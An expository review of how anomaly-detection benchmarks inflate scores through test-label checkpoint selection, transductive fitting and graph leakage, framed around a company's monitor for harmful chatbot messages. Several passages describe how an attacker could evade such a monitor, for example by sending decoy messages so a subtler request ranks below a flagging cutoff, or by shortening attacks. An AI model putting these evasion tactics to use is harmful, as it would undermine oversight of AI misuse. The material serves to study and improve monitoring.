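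1. Split the known harmless messages into a reference set and a calibration set.
2. Mix the calibration set with today's batch, and train a classifier to tell the reference set from the mixture. A message's score is the classifier's estimate of the chance that it came from the mixture. Only the mixture contains attacks, so a good classifier gives attacks high scores.
3. Compute each test message's p-value by comparing its score with the calibration scores.
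4. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

The classifier is trained without labels showing which messages in the mixture are calibration messages, so reordering the mixture must not change the scoring rule. Marandon and colleagues prove that if this holds and the harmless messages are exchangeable, the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of the batch that is harmless. This limit holds however bad the classifier is. The company can also try several classifiers and keep the one that flags the most messages, as long as the whole selection treats the mixture symmetrically.

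The tests of AdaDetect used batches of 1,000 items, 10% of them anomalous, with 5,000 known normal items and a target false discovery rate of 10%. Over 100 runs per dataset, every version of AdaDetect had an average false discovery rate of 9% or less. The table compares the detection rates of the best detector that learned only from normal items and of AdaDetect with a random forest, a standard classifier.

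| Dataset | Normal items alone | AdaDetect, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% |
| Credit-card fraud | 39% | 85% |
| Network intrusions | 56% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% |
| Musk molecules | 0% | 4% |
| Handwritten digits | 3% | 3% |

The last two rows show that a limit on false alarms does not guarantee detection. A support vector machine raised the detection rate to 40% on the musk data, and a neural network designed for images raised it to 93% on the digits.

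These gains may not carry over to rare harms. Marandon and colleagues show that AdaDetect comes close to the best possible detection rate, but they assume that the share of anomalies is well above √(V/m), where m is the number of messages and V measures the classifier's flexibility and is at least 1 for any useful classifier. With 10,000 messages, this threshold is at least 1%, so the assumption fails in the chatbot example, where the prevalence is 1%. The limit on false discoveries would still hold there, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the monitor would catch much.

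Exchangeability is hard for a live monitor to satisfy. If the known harmless messages date from last month and the company has since added a translation feature, the classifier can separate the mixture from the reference set by detecting translation requests. It will then flag these requests because they are statistically new, even though they are harmless. Weighted versions of conformal prediction try to correct for such shifts.

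The guarantee also applies only if the company reruns the procedure on each batch. If it uses today's classifier tomorrow, that classifier will have been trained on the calibration messages but not on tomorrow's messages. A flexible classifier may have partly memorized the mixture, which would raise the calibration scores. New attacks would then get higher p-values than they should, and the monitor would miss more of them.

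### What transductive bounds promise

Conformal methods limit false alarms, while transductive learning theory bounds the average loss on the test inputs, which also counts missed attacks. Yang analyses a fixed collection of inputs in which someone labels m of them, chosen uniformly at random, and the learner predicts the labels of the rest. The only randomness is in which inputs get labels, so the bound holds whether the inputs came from one attacker or a thousand. This suits the company that must search an archive once, if its reviewers label a random sample of that archive. Labels from user complaints or last month's traffic are not such a sample, and the bound does not cover inputs outside the collection.

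Seeing the test inputs doesn't improve the worst-case rate of learning. Suppose some rule in a class labels every input correctly, and the class has VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With m labelled inputs and at least as many test inputs, the lowest error any method can guarantee is of order d/m, whether the method sees the test inputs (transductive learning) or not (inductive learning).

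Large constants also make such bounds hard to use. Suppose the company labels 500 messages of its archive and considers only monitors that err on at most 1% of the archive. At 95% confidence, the terms for chance variation in Yang's main inequality add up to about 25 percentage points. A monitor that never flags anything errs on only 1% of an archive with 1% prevalence, so a bound this loose can't show that a monitor is useful.

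Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, explain why the inputs help so little in ordinary learning. Someone with n labelled examples and one new input can hide the labels of about half the examples, put the new input among them at random, and run a transductive method on that artificial batch. The method's expected error on the new input is the same as its expected error on a real batch with half as many labelled examples. Seeing a real batch of that size therefore helps at most as much as doubling the labelled data. This fits with what Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien suggest, that other unlabelled data from the same source would help just as much.

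The argument fails when an attacker alters the test inputs, because the examples with hidden labels are unaltered and don't represent altered ones. Suppose the attacker can change each message by up to a fixed distance. Montasser and colleagues' method searches for a rule that labels the training examples correctly and gives each test message the same label as every original it could have come from. If some rule in the class would make no errors against an attacker who could change messages by up to twice that distance, then with probability 1 − δ the error on the altered batch is at most (d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n, for n training and n test messages. With d = 10, n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, this is about 11%.

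The best inductive guarantee they knew of required a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. But the two guarantees are not directly comparable, because the inductive one needs a rule that withstands only the attacker's actual reach. The transductive result also requires the attacker to commit to every alteration before the learner sees the batch. Someone who submits a finished set of posts for overnight review meets this requirement, but a chatbot user who gets an answer after each message does not, because they can keep adjusting the next one.

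### Verdicts that depend on the rest of the batch

When a method learns from the batch, its verdict on an input can depend on the other inputs in the batch. Medical researchers found this problem with genomic signatures, which predict a patient's survival or response to treatment from the activity of a set of genes. *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine* (Leek, 2015) describes a common step in which researchers subtract each gene's average across the test group before applying the prediction rule. Suppose a patient's level of some gene is 7 and the rule treats values above average as high risk. The patient is rated high risk in a group that averages 5 and low risk in one that averages 9. A study of public breast-cancer data led by Leek's student Prasad Patil found that predictions could change with the size or make-up of the group. The team's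 alternative compares genes within one patient, so the other patients can't affect the result.

Attackers can manipulate a monitor whose decisions depend on the batch, and the effect depends on the rule. If the company always flags its 200 highest-scoring messages, an attacker can send 200 blatant decoys so that a subtler request ranks below them and goes unflagged. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the same decoys would loosen the cutoff. This would make the subtler request easier to catch, but the monitor would also flag more harmless messages, because the procedure limits wrong flags only as a share of all flags.

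*Mixing Configurations for Downstream Prediction* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses clusters of similar inputs to improve predictions, found that small batches cause a different problem. The method groups inputs at several levels of detail and gives a predictor a weighted mix of information about the groups. By default, it finds new clusters in each test batch. An inductive version instead assigns each new input to the nearest cluster from training. The table gives accuracy on a molecule dataset and an image dataset.

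| Source of clusters | Molecules | Images |
|---|---|---|
| No clusters | 84.7% | 74.2% |
| Test batch of 20 | 87.2% | 73.9% |
| Test batch of 30 | 88.6% | 74.9% |
| Test batch of 50 | 89.7% | 75.5% |
| Test batch of 200 | 90.3% | 75.8% |
| Training data, any batch size | 89.3% | 75.4% |

With 20 images per batch, the clusters were so unreliable that the predictor was more accurate without them. With 200 inputs per batch, the batch version was the most accurate on both datasets, but the inductive version kept 82% of the batch version's gain on molecules and 75% on images. A monitor that has to judge each message as it arrives could use the inductive version, which was less accurate than the batch version by 1.0 percentage points on molecules and 0.4 on images.

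## Controlled experiments in anomaly detection

Researchers can measure inflation directly by changing only the data they use to tune a detector. In anomaly detection, tuning with labelled anomalies from the test set, or from the same source as the test set, has inflated AUROC by between half a point and 20 points. Fitting a detector to unlabelled test inputs has had much smaller effects, some negative. All AUROC figures in this section are on a scale of 0 to 100, where random guessing scores 50.

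### Choosing a model version with the test labels

Lu and Yan, in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, study detectors that decide whether a whole graph is unusual, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The detectors train only on normal graphs. During training, the program saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and someone has to choose which one to use.

UB-GOLD, a public benchmark of 12 such detectors, uses the test labels for this choice. Its shared code computes AUROC on the test set at intervals and keeps the checkpoint with the highest value. On 6 May 2024 the developers added a validation set of normal graphs only, and later that day they added a rule that keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation AUROC. The next day they replaced the validation set with the test set, apparently because AUROC is undefined when there are no anomalies to rank.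 In their paper they disclose that they tuned the detectors' settings on test performance, and they call the results upper bounds, but they do not mention the checkpoint rule.

Lu and Yan trained each detector and then compared three rules for choosing among the checkpoints saved during that run. The benchmark's rule is to keep the checkpoint with the best test AUROC. The second is to use the final checkpoint. The third is to use the checkpoint with the lowest average anomaly score on a held-out set of normal graphs, which requires no labelled anomalies. Because the checkpoints all come from the same run, any difference in AUROC between the rules comes from the choice of checkpoint.

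Averaged over the 12 detectors and nine datasets, test-label selection scored 5.12 points above the final checkpoint (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24) and 4.13 points above the rule based on held-out normal graphs. Every detector gained at least 2 points over both alternatives. The table shows three detectors and a simple reference method based on graph statistics such as size and counts of small substructures.

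| Detector | Checkpoint with the best test AUROC | Final checkpoint | Checkpoint chosen on held-out normal graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVTGAD | 76.1 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| SIGNET | 74.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| InfoGraph-IF | 69.5 | 59.8 | 64.1 |
| Simple statistics | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.1 |

These gaps are large enough to change conclusions. With test-label selection, InfoGraph-IF appears to beat the simple statistics by 7.4 points, but its final checkpoint scores 2.3 points below them. CVTGAD leads SIGNET by 1.4 points with test-label selection but trails it by 0.5 points with selection on held-out normal graphs.

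The average gap stayed nearly the same when Lu and Yan changed the random seed for training or replaced the tuned settings with the defaults. It grew to 9.84 points in a harder test of the rule, where the anomalies came from a different dataset than the normal graphs. Tuning the settings on test labels mattered less, adding 1.53 points over the defaults in the main comparison and showing no clear benefit in the harder test.

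A poor label-free rule would exaggerate the gap, so Lu and Yan tried several others, such as choosing the checkpoint with the lowest training loss. None that covered all 12 detectors came closer to test-label selection than the rule based on held-out normal graphs. But that rule sometimes fails badly. On one molecule dataset, it chose a checkpoint with an AUROC of 14.5 for a detector whose final checkpoint scored 76.8. Developers without labelled anomalies have no dependable way to choose a checkpoint, which helps explain why they are tempted to use the test labels.

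### How much of the gain was luck

Checkpoints chosen with the labels may really be better, or they may just have happened to do well on those particular test graphs. To separate the two effects, Lu and Yan split each test set at random into halves A and B, with nearly the same share of anomalies in each. They chose one checkpoint with the labels in A and another with the labels in B, and scored both on B. They repeated this 200 times for each of 480 training runs, which covered all 12 detectors on eight of the datasets.

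| Checkpoint | Average AUROC on half B |
|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | 61.64 |
| Chosen with the labels in half A | 64.50 |
| Chosen with the labels in half B | 68.14 |

Choosing the checkpoint with separate labelled graphs gave a real improvement of 2.86 points over the final checkpoint (95% interval 0.88 to 4.94). Choosing and reporting on the same graphs added another 3.64 points (1.70 to 5.64), which is inflation relative to performance on new graphs from the same source. Inflation therefore made up 56% of the total gap of 6.50 points, but the intervals are too wide to support a more precise estimate than "about half".

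On the full test sets, the same runs had a total gap of only 5.48 points. Halving a test set makes its scores noisier, which increases the selection bias. Some halves were tiny. On one dataset, half B had 40 graphs, and only eight or nine were normal.

The average also combines very different results across detectors. Most of InfoGraph-IF's gain was real, with 8.44 points of improvement and 3.04 of inflation. GOOD-D improved by only 0.28 points, with 6.34 points of inflation. SIGNET did slightly worse on new graphs with a checkpoint chosen by labels than with its final one, though the difference was within the margin of error, and its inflation was 6.33 points. A single correction factor would therefore be wrong for most detectors.

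Lu and Yan also shuffled the test labels, so that one checkpoint could outperform another only by chance. Picking the best checkpoint still raised AUROC by 3.80 points over the final one, compared with 5.32 points for the real labels on the same runs. The 3.80 points are an upper limit on the gain from chance, not an estimate of it, because they come from the best score in the whole run, while the benchmark's rule ends the search after 30 evaluations without improvement.

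In another check, they used the labels to pick a training step in one run, then took the checkpoint from the same step of a run with a different random seed. About half of the gain carried over (2.55 of 5.32 points). The chosen step was evidently a good time to stop training for some detectors, such as InfoGraph-IF, which kept 7.15 of its 10.13 points. SIGNET, however, scored 2.69 points below its final checkpoint.

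The intended users of these detectors have no labelled anomalies, so they cannot obtain the real improvement of 2.86 points. A company that has some can obtain it by choosing a checkpoint with one labelled set and reporting results on another. Only the 3.64 points of inflation are false for such a company, whereas the whole gap is false for a company with no labels.

### How widespread the practice is

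Lu and Yan also read the code of 14 other projects in the field. Eight use test labels to choose checkpoints or settings, five do not, and for one, the code does not show which results the paper reports. Lu and Yan do not claim that the published figures came from the versions of the code they read.

The practice can lead a paper to report the score of an almost untrained model. One of the eight, GLADPro, reports results from the training step with the best average test AUROC. On a molecule dataset called AIDS, that was the first step, with an AUROC of 55.25. By the end of training, AUROC had fallen to 33.52, well below the 50 expected from guessing.

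Inflated scores can also spread from paper to paper, because researchers often copy earlier results instead of rerunning old detectors. Of the 90 baseline scores reported in both UB-GOLD and a 2026 paper on a detector called GLASS, 89 are identical. Yet the two papers define anomalies differently on five datasets, where UB-GOLD treats the more common class as anomalous, while GLASS always treats the rarer one as anomalous.

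Some of these detectors also use the test inputs without their labels. CVTGAD, GOOD-D and SIGNET normalize their scores over all the graphs in a test batch, so each graph's score depends on the others. The 5.12 points do not measure this effect, because it is present under all three checkpoint rules. In HC-GLAD, a bug lets neighbouring graphs in a batch affect each other. When Lu and Yan put the same test graphs in 20 different orders, HC-GLAD's AUROC varied by about 2.5 points.

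Even a score obtained without using test labels for selection may not carry over to other data. In the AIDS dataset, graph size alone separates the two classes with an AUROC of 98.7. When Lu and Yan compared normal graphs only with anomalous graphs of similar size, the average AUROC of eight detectors across six datasets fell from 61.1 to 53.8. A monitor for chat messages could have the same weakness if the attacks in its test set were all unusually long, and an attacker could then evade it by sending shorter messages.

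### New samples and new sources

Randomly splitting a test set protects against chance results, but both halves still share the same accidental features. Lee and Kang, in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this matters for detectors that flag images unlike those a classifier was trained on. They used 11 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and six for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The unfamiliar images came from other collections (five for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100), such as textures, wild species, handwritten digits and house numbers.

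The researchers split every collection into a fitting half and a test half. Under the "within" protocol, they fitted the detector on normal images and the fitting half of the collection they would test it on. Under the "hold-out" protocol, they replaced that half with the fitting halves of all the other collections and kept the test images the same. Inflation is the gap between the two AUROCs, averaged over the collections.

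Neither protocol tests the detector on images from the fitting half, so memorized images can't explain the gap. The table shows that the gap grew as the fit became more flexible. The 13 summary scores include the distance from an image to the classifier's nearest class. The features are the classifier's full internal representation of the image.

| What the tuner fits | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out | Inflation |
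|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0.00 | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0.00 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 0.52 | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.53 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
| A neural network on the 13 scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 3.53 | 87.62 | 79.77 | 7.85 |
| Weights for all the features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.26 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.82 |

On ImageNet, fitting weights for all the features appeared to add 9.78 points over a score that needs no fitting, but the gain was only 2.52 points on an unfamiliar source. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points became a loss of 6.14 on an unfamiliar source, so a developer who trusted the within protocol would have replaced the better detector with the worse one.

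The difference is more serious at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, the ImageNet detector caught 95% of unfamiliar images under the within protocol and 65% under the hold-out protocol. For CIFAR-100, the detection rate fell from 74% to 20%.

Fitting and testing a detector on different images from the same collection doesn't remove the problem, because the detector can learn to recognize the collection rather than what makes an image unfamiliar. Suppose the classifier treats most texture photographs as slightly similar to honeycombs. A detector fitted on half of them can learn that anything close to the honeycomb class is unfamiliar. It will do very well on the other half, but the fitting won't help it detect house numbers.

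Lee and Kang tested this explanation by comparing two detectors. They computed each image's distance from every class, then gave one detector the distances in class order and the other the same distances sorted by size. Sorting keeps all the numbers but hides which distance belongs to which class. Inflation was 8.33 points on ImageNet and 16.83 on CIFAR-100 with the distances in class order, compared with 3.11 and 6.83 when they were sorted. Class order gave the higher inflation for all 17 classifiers.

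Changing the input affected inflation much more than enlarging the model did. Increasing the model fitted to the 13 summary scores from 13 parameters to about 540,000 raised inflation by only 1.61 points and lowered AUROC under the hold-out protocol by 0.34. With 13 parameters in both cases, inflation on ImageNet was 1.94 points for the summary scores and 10.92 points for 13 random combinations of the features.

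### The size of the gap as a length and an angle

Lee and Kang derive a formula for the gap for linear detectors. In it, Δ is the difference between the average features of an unfamiliar collection and those of normal images. They assume that the features have the same spread in both groups, and they measure lengths and angles relative to that spread. A linear detector projects the features onto one direction, so it separates the groups by the component of Δ along that direction.

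Under the within protocol, the best direction is that of Δ itself, so the separation is the full length ‖Δ‖. Under the hold-out protocol, the fit points in the average direction of the other collections. If that direction makes an angle θ with Δ, the separation is only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The gap is therefore

‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ).

If every kind of unfamiliar image differs from normal ones in the same direction, θ is zero and so is the gap between the two protocols. If the separation is 2 standard deviations and θ is 60 degrees (cos θ = 0.5), the within protocol gives an AUROC of 92 and the hold-out protocol gives 76. With the same separation and a cos θ of 0.9, the hold-out AUROC is 90.

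The formula explains why the features cause more inflation than the summary scores. The summary scores separate the groups more strongly, and in a direction that the different collections share. For the 13 summary scores on ImageNet, the average length was 1.61 and the average cosine 0.891, so the formula gives a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations. Lee and Kang measured 0.17. For 13 random combinations of the features, the length was only 0.55, but the cosine was 0.403, so the formula gives about 0.33. The measured gap was 0.41.

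Across 274 combinations of input and classifier, the predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.973. A developer can compute the prediction from the fitting data alone, without running the hold-out protocol. The prediction requires several collections of anomalies, and it doesn't cover a future attack that differs from normal inputs in a direction none of those collections shares. It is exact only for linear detectors with unlimited data. For the widest fits, the measured gap was about three quarters of the predicted one.

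The inflation fell each time Lee and Kang made the data for the hold-out fit more varied by adding another collection, and it was still falling when they ran out of collections. This suggests that a few examples from many kinds of attack may help a safety team more than many examples of one kind.

Image researchers often tune a single constant on a collection that the benchmark designates for validation, then use that constant for every test collection. This practice caused almost no inflation, at −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. But the experiment had little chance of finding any. The designated collection is also one of the test collections, so the constant was tuned on the target source in only one of five cases for ImageNet and one of six for CIFAR-100. A single constant also has little room to inflate results, since even tuning it on the target every time inflated them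 by only 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. Tuning on the designated collection brought little benefit either, as the tuned constant was 0.27 points better than the score that needs no fitting on ImageNet and 0.10 worse on CIFAR-100.

### Using the test inputs without labels

Many classic anomaly detectors are transductive, meaning they score only the items they were fitted on. *ADBench* (2022), a large benchmark of detectors for tabular data, adapted all of its methods to score new items and ran them with default settings. This prevented the detectors from being fitted to the test inputs or tuned with the test labels, so the field already has a precedent for keeping test data separate.

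Fitting a detector to the test inputs can lower its score as well as raise it. Suppose a detector flags messages that are far from their nearest neighbours, and one attacker has sent sixty variants of a request. If the detector compares each message with the rest of today's batch, every variant has 59 close neighbours and appears normal, whereas all sixty stand out when compared with last month's harmless messages.

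Siddiquee, Rafsani and colleagues (2026), in *AUCp*, compared the transductive and inductive protocols for Brainomaly, a detector of disease in brain scans. Brainomaly trains on scans of healthy people together with an unlabelled mixture of healthy and diseased scans. For each of two conditions, Alzheimer's disease and headache, the team made two separate mixtures, trained one model on each, and scored both models on both mixtures. This tested each model transductively on the mixture it had trained on and inductively on the other.

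This design is unusually informative because both models have unlabelled scans from the same source and in nearly the same number, so any difference beyond chance must come from training on the scans being judged. In 2006, Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien knew of no experiment that isolated this effect. The table gives averages over the two mixtures. FID selects the checkpoint that generates the most realistic images of healthy brains, and AUCp is the team's own selection rule.

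| Condition and selection rule | Transductive | Inductive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, FID | 64.76 | 64.21 | +0.55 |
| Alzheimer's, AUCp | 66.76 | 65.50 | +1.26 |
| Headache, FID | 89.64 | 87.96 | +1.68 |
| Headache, AUCp | 89.08 | 89.60 | −0.52 |

The transductive protocol scored 0.7 points higher on average, with differences on single mixtures ranging from −2.5 to +5.3 points. Siddiquee and colleagues call the two protocols statistically the same because the p-values were above 0.005. But a non-significant difference does not prove equality, and a cut-off of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 makes a real difference harder to establish. Each Alzheimer's mixture had 653 scans, which gives an AUROC near 65 a standard error of about 2 points. The experiment makes a large advantage unlikely but could easily have missed one of a point or two.

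AUCp itself uses the test inputs to choose a checkpoint. It labels all the training scans as healthy and all the scans in the mixture as diseased, then picks the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on these makeshift labels. On the Alzheimer's data, this pseudo-AUROC had a correlation of about 0.96 with the true one. The rule can help when a training run goes wrong. For one brain tumour detector, it chose a checkpoint with an AUROC of 82.8, while the final checkpoint had 22.1. The team chose and scored that checkpoint on the same images, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain would hold on new scans.

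The rule would rate a model as perfect if it merely recognized its own training scans, even if it called every new scan diseased. Siddiquee and colleagues argue that this can't happen if the training set is large and fully represents healthy scans. AdaDetect deals with a similar danger more directly, by hiding some known normal items in the mixture. AUCp also did less well on graph data. In Lu and Yan's pilot with four graph detectors, it was no better on average than choosing with held-out normal graphs, and for SIGNET it lowered AUROC by 6.5 points.

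Broad comparisons of detectors provide less evidence on this point than their size suggests. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* covers 45 detectors on 47 tabular datasets, with five runs of each, and summarizes the results mainly by average rank. If fitting to the test inputs raised every affected detector's score by two points, many of those detectors would keep the same rank. Measuring the inflation requires scoring the same detector on the same test items with and without this fitting, as in the brain-scan experiment.

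### The share of anomalies in the test set

Researchers can also raise F1 by changing the make-up of the test set, without changing the detector or looking at any labels. Fourure and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *Anomaly Detection*, several years before the experiments above. When they kept the training set fixed and added anomalies to the test set, both F1 and average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, went up.

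In the chatbot example, the monitor's F1 is 0.53 when 1% of messages are harmful. With the same threshold, detection rate and false-positive rate, F1 is 0.84 when 10% are harmful and 0.88 when half are. Someone who trains a detector only on normal items can raise its F1 in this way just by moving normal items from the test set to the training set.

Fourure and colleagues show that the effect is stronger when the tuner knows the share of anomalies and flags exactly that share of the test set. As the share rises, the threshold falls, so the detection rate rises, along with precision and F1. This tuning looks harmless because it uses only one number about the test set and no individual labels.

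AUROC doesn't depend on the share of anomalies, which is a good reason to report it when that share differs between test sets. In one dataset that Lu and Yan used, about 78% of the test graphs count as anomalous, so flagging every graph gives an F1 of 0.88 even though it doesn't separate anomalous graphs from normal ones.

### Rules that keep the test labels out of reach

Some benchmarks now make selection on test labels difficult or at least visible. MVTec AD 2, a benchmark for anomaly detection in images, keeps its test labels on an evaluation server, as Lu and Yan note, so developers can't compute a test AUROC at every step of training. ADer, a software library for comparing image detectors, fixes in advance the rule for choosing a checkpoint. DomainBed, a benchmark for classifiers that must work on new kinds of data, allows selection on the test domain but reports it separately as an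 oracle result.

A server does not stop every form of tuning. If teams can download the test images, they can still fit their detectors to those images without labels, unless the rules forbid it. If the server returns a score for each submission, teams can also submit many versions and keep the best, so the organizers need to limit the number of attempts.

Earlier studies of large public test sets found that many teams can reuse them for years with little overfitting. Lu and Yan point out that this differs from using test labels to choose a checkpoint in every training run. Many of the test sets in their graph benchmarks are also small, which increases the bias. Safety teams with few examples of real attacks have test sets more like these than like the large public ones.

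## Paired comparisons in graph learning

Fraud detectors often treat accounts or payments as nodes in a network, because launderers and scam rings leave traces in who pays whom. This structure makes it harder to keep test inputs out of training. A developer can delete the test rows from a table of separate messages, but in a graph, what a detector learns about a training item may depend on test items connected to it. In one matched comparison, access to test items during training appeared to lower a detector's F1 by 39.5 points, but the published explanation for that figure does not hold up. F1 and AUROC run from 0 to 1 in this section, and a point is 0.01.

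### How test nodes get into training

A graph neural network scores the nodes of a graph, such as accounts or transactions, by message passing. In each round, it combines every node's value with its neighbours' values. After two rounds, a node's value also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. Plain averaging illustrates the principle, though real networks use long lists of numbers and learn how to weight them.

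Suppose five accounts form a chain, A–B–C–D–E, in which each edge is a payment. The developer knows the labels of A, B and C, while D and E are the test accounts. The accounts have the values 1, 2, 3, 10 and 14 on some feature. In each round, the network replaces a node's value with the average over that node and its neighbours. D and E can then affect training in several ways, none of which requires their labels.

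The edge between C and D brings D's feature into training. After one round, C's value is (2 + 3 + 10)/3, or 5. If the developer deletes D and E before training, C's value is (2 + 3)/2, or 2.5. After a second round, B's value is 2.8 with the test accounts and 2.0 without them, even though B has no test account as a neighbour. The edge affects C even without D's feature. If the developer keeps the edge but sets D's value to zero, C's value after one round is 1.7 instead of 2.5, because the average covers three nodes instead of two.

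Suppose C never paid D, so no edge joins the training accounts to the test accounts. Test values can still affect the training accounts' values through batch normalisation, a common step that subtracts the mean over all the nodes in the network's current pass and divides by their standard deviation. C's normalised value is +1.2 when the pass includes only A, B and C, whose mean is 2, but −0.6 when it includes all five accounts, whose mean is 6.

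Features that someone else computed are the hardest to check. Suppose A's feature is the total amount it has ever received, and the data provider calculated that total a year later. The total includes payments from the test period, and deleting D and E does not remove them.

### The same detector with and without the test period

The Elliptic dataset, which Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, contains 203,769 Bitcoin transactions from 49 time steps about two weeks apart. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, labelled 4,545 of them illicit and 42,019 licit. Researchers usually train on the first 34 steps and test on the last 15. Those 15 steps contain 16,670 labelled transactions, of which 1,083 are illicit.

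Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, trained GraphSAGE, a graph neural network designed to handle unseen nodes, as a detector on this dataset in two ways. In the transductive version, the network processed the whole graph at every training step but learned only from the training period's labels. In the inductive version, Maganti deleted all test-period transactions and their edges before training. Both versions used the same settings and the same ten random seeds, which fix chance elements such as the starting weights.

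| Average over ten seeds | Transductive | Inductive |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.294 | 0.689 |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Detection rate | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.846 | 0.928 |

The version with access to the test inputs therefore scored much worse, though much of the difference reflects the threshold. At these rates, the transductive version flagged about 4,500 of the 16,670 test transactions, with a false-positive rate of roughly 24%, while the inductive version flagged about 1,000, with a rate of roughly 2%. The transductive version also ranked transactions less well, but its AUROC was only 8.2 points lower. A higher threshold might have recovered part of the lost F1.

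### Why edges cannot explain the gap

Edges between training and test transactions cannot explain the gap, because the dataset has none. Weber and colleagues state that no edge connects different time steps, Maganti reports the same when describing the graph, and the test period begins at a new time step. Message passing therefore gives each training transaction the same value whether or not the test transactions are present, as with the five accounts without the payment from C to D. Maganti nevertheless attributes the gap to such edges, arguing that message passing mixed features from the later period, when the fraud had changed, into the training transactions, and that the network learned a blurred boundary as a result.

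Batch normalisation is a more likely explanation for the gap. Maganti's GraphSAGE applies it after every round of message passing. Test-period transactions make up a third of the graph, so they affect the means and standard deviations that the network uses in training. Edges within the test period can also influence training, but only through these statistics. The initial scaling of the features can't explain the gap, because both versions used the same scaling, fitted on data from both periods.

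Normalisation may not account for all of it either. Maganti compared the features in each test step with those in training and found only modest drift, so adding the test period should not change the averages much. The fall in the share of illicit transactions was much larger, but normalisation does not use that share directly.

Another experiment in the paper adds to the doubt. Maganti trained GraphSAGE and got F1 scores of 0.290 with the real edges, 0.380 with randomly shuffled edges and 0.316 with no edges. A detector with no edges can't suffer from leakage along them, yet it scored almost as badly as the transductive version. Maganti describes this experiment as inductive, but the F1 score with the real edges is close to the transductive 0.294 and far from the inductive 0.689. The precision and AUROC with the real edges also match the transductive version almost exactly. Either the description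 is wrong or something other than access to the test period produces the low scores.

Both versions also involved test-label selection, because Maganti ended training when F1 on the test period stopped improving. The inductive protocol kept the test inputs out of training, but the test labels still determined when training ended, so even 0.689 may be inflated.

The transductive result also looks odd beside earlier work. Maganti lists four published graph networks with F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.77 and classes them all as transductive. If access to the test period is as harmful as the experiment suggests, those networks should have scored poorly too. However, the list is unreliable. Weber and colleagues say they trained their network inductively, and Lo, Kulatilleke and colleagues (2022) also trained theirs inductively in *Inspection-L*. They trained a graph network on the 34 training steps, applied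 it to the other 15, and gave its output to a random forest together with the original features.

| Result | According to Maganti | In the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, Weber and colleagues | 0.70, transductive | 0.628, or 0.705 for a variant, inductive |
| Random forest, Weber and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.788 |
| Graph network and random forest, Lo and colleagues | 0.75, transductive | 0.828, inductive |

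With these corrections, Maganti's inductive score of 0.689 is in the usual range for graph networks on this dataset, and the transductive score of 0.294 is the outlier. This could mean that access to the test period greatly lowers the score in this one implementation, or that the transductive code has a bug.

The 39.5 points are therefore a repeatable difference between two runs of one program, but not a usable estimate of the effect of access to test inputs. Maganti gives a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻¹², but that only rules out chance differences between seeds, and a programming error would also recur with every seed. To separate the explanations, someone could keep the whole graph in training but compute the normalisation statistics from the training transactions alone. Because no edges connect the periods, the two versions should then score the same apart from chance. If a large gap remained,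 they would have to differ in some other way.

### Where access seemed to help

Taken at face value, another comparison in the same paper suggests that access to the test period inflated a score by 10.8 points. Maganti trained a random forest on the original features plus the 256 internal values that GraphSAGE computes for each transaction. An earlier draft reported an F1 of 0.807 for this hybrid, using a network that had processed the whole graph in training. With a network trained only on the earlier period, F1 was 0.699.

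But this is not a matched pair like the GraphSAGE experiment, since the higher figure comes from the earlier draft. Something other than leakage may also explain the drop. A random forest on the original features alone scored 0.823, better than either hybrid, so adding the network's values lowered the score in both cases. Maganti's networks reached F1 scores of 0.97 to 0.99 in training, compared with 0.55 to 0.70 on the test period. Because the network's values are almost perfect predictors on the training transactions, a forest trained on those same transactions will rely on them too much. If the network in the earlier draft produced values that fit the training labels less closely, the forest would have relied more on the original features and scored closer to 0.823.

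One of Maganti's control experiments fits this explanation. Replacing GraphSAGE with a network of the same size that ignored the edges produced a hybrid that scored 0.680, so a hybrid can score badly without any graph. Maganti suggests instead that the 256 extra values crowd out the original features, because a random forest considers only a random subset of features at each step. This crowding would have affected the hybrid in the earlier draft just as much, so it can't explain the drop from 0.807.

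The random forest on the original features performs most consistently. It scored 0.821 in Maganti's main comparison, above every graph network in the paper, and Weber and colleagues also found it better than their graph networks. Lo and colleagues reached 0.828 by adding their network's output, but that output alone gave an F1 of only 0.061. The forest's score could still be affected by leakage, even though it passes no messages and uses no batch normalisation, because it depends entirely on features that Elliptic computed.

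### Features from after the test period

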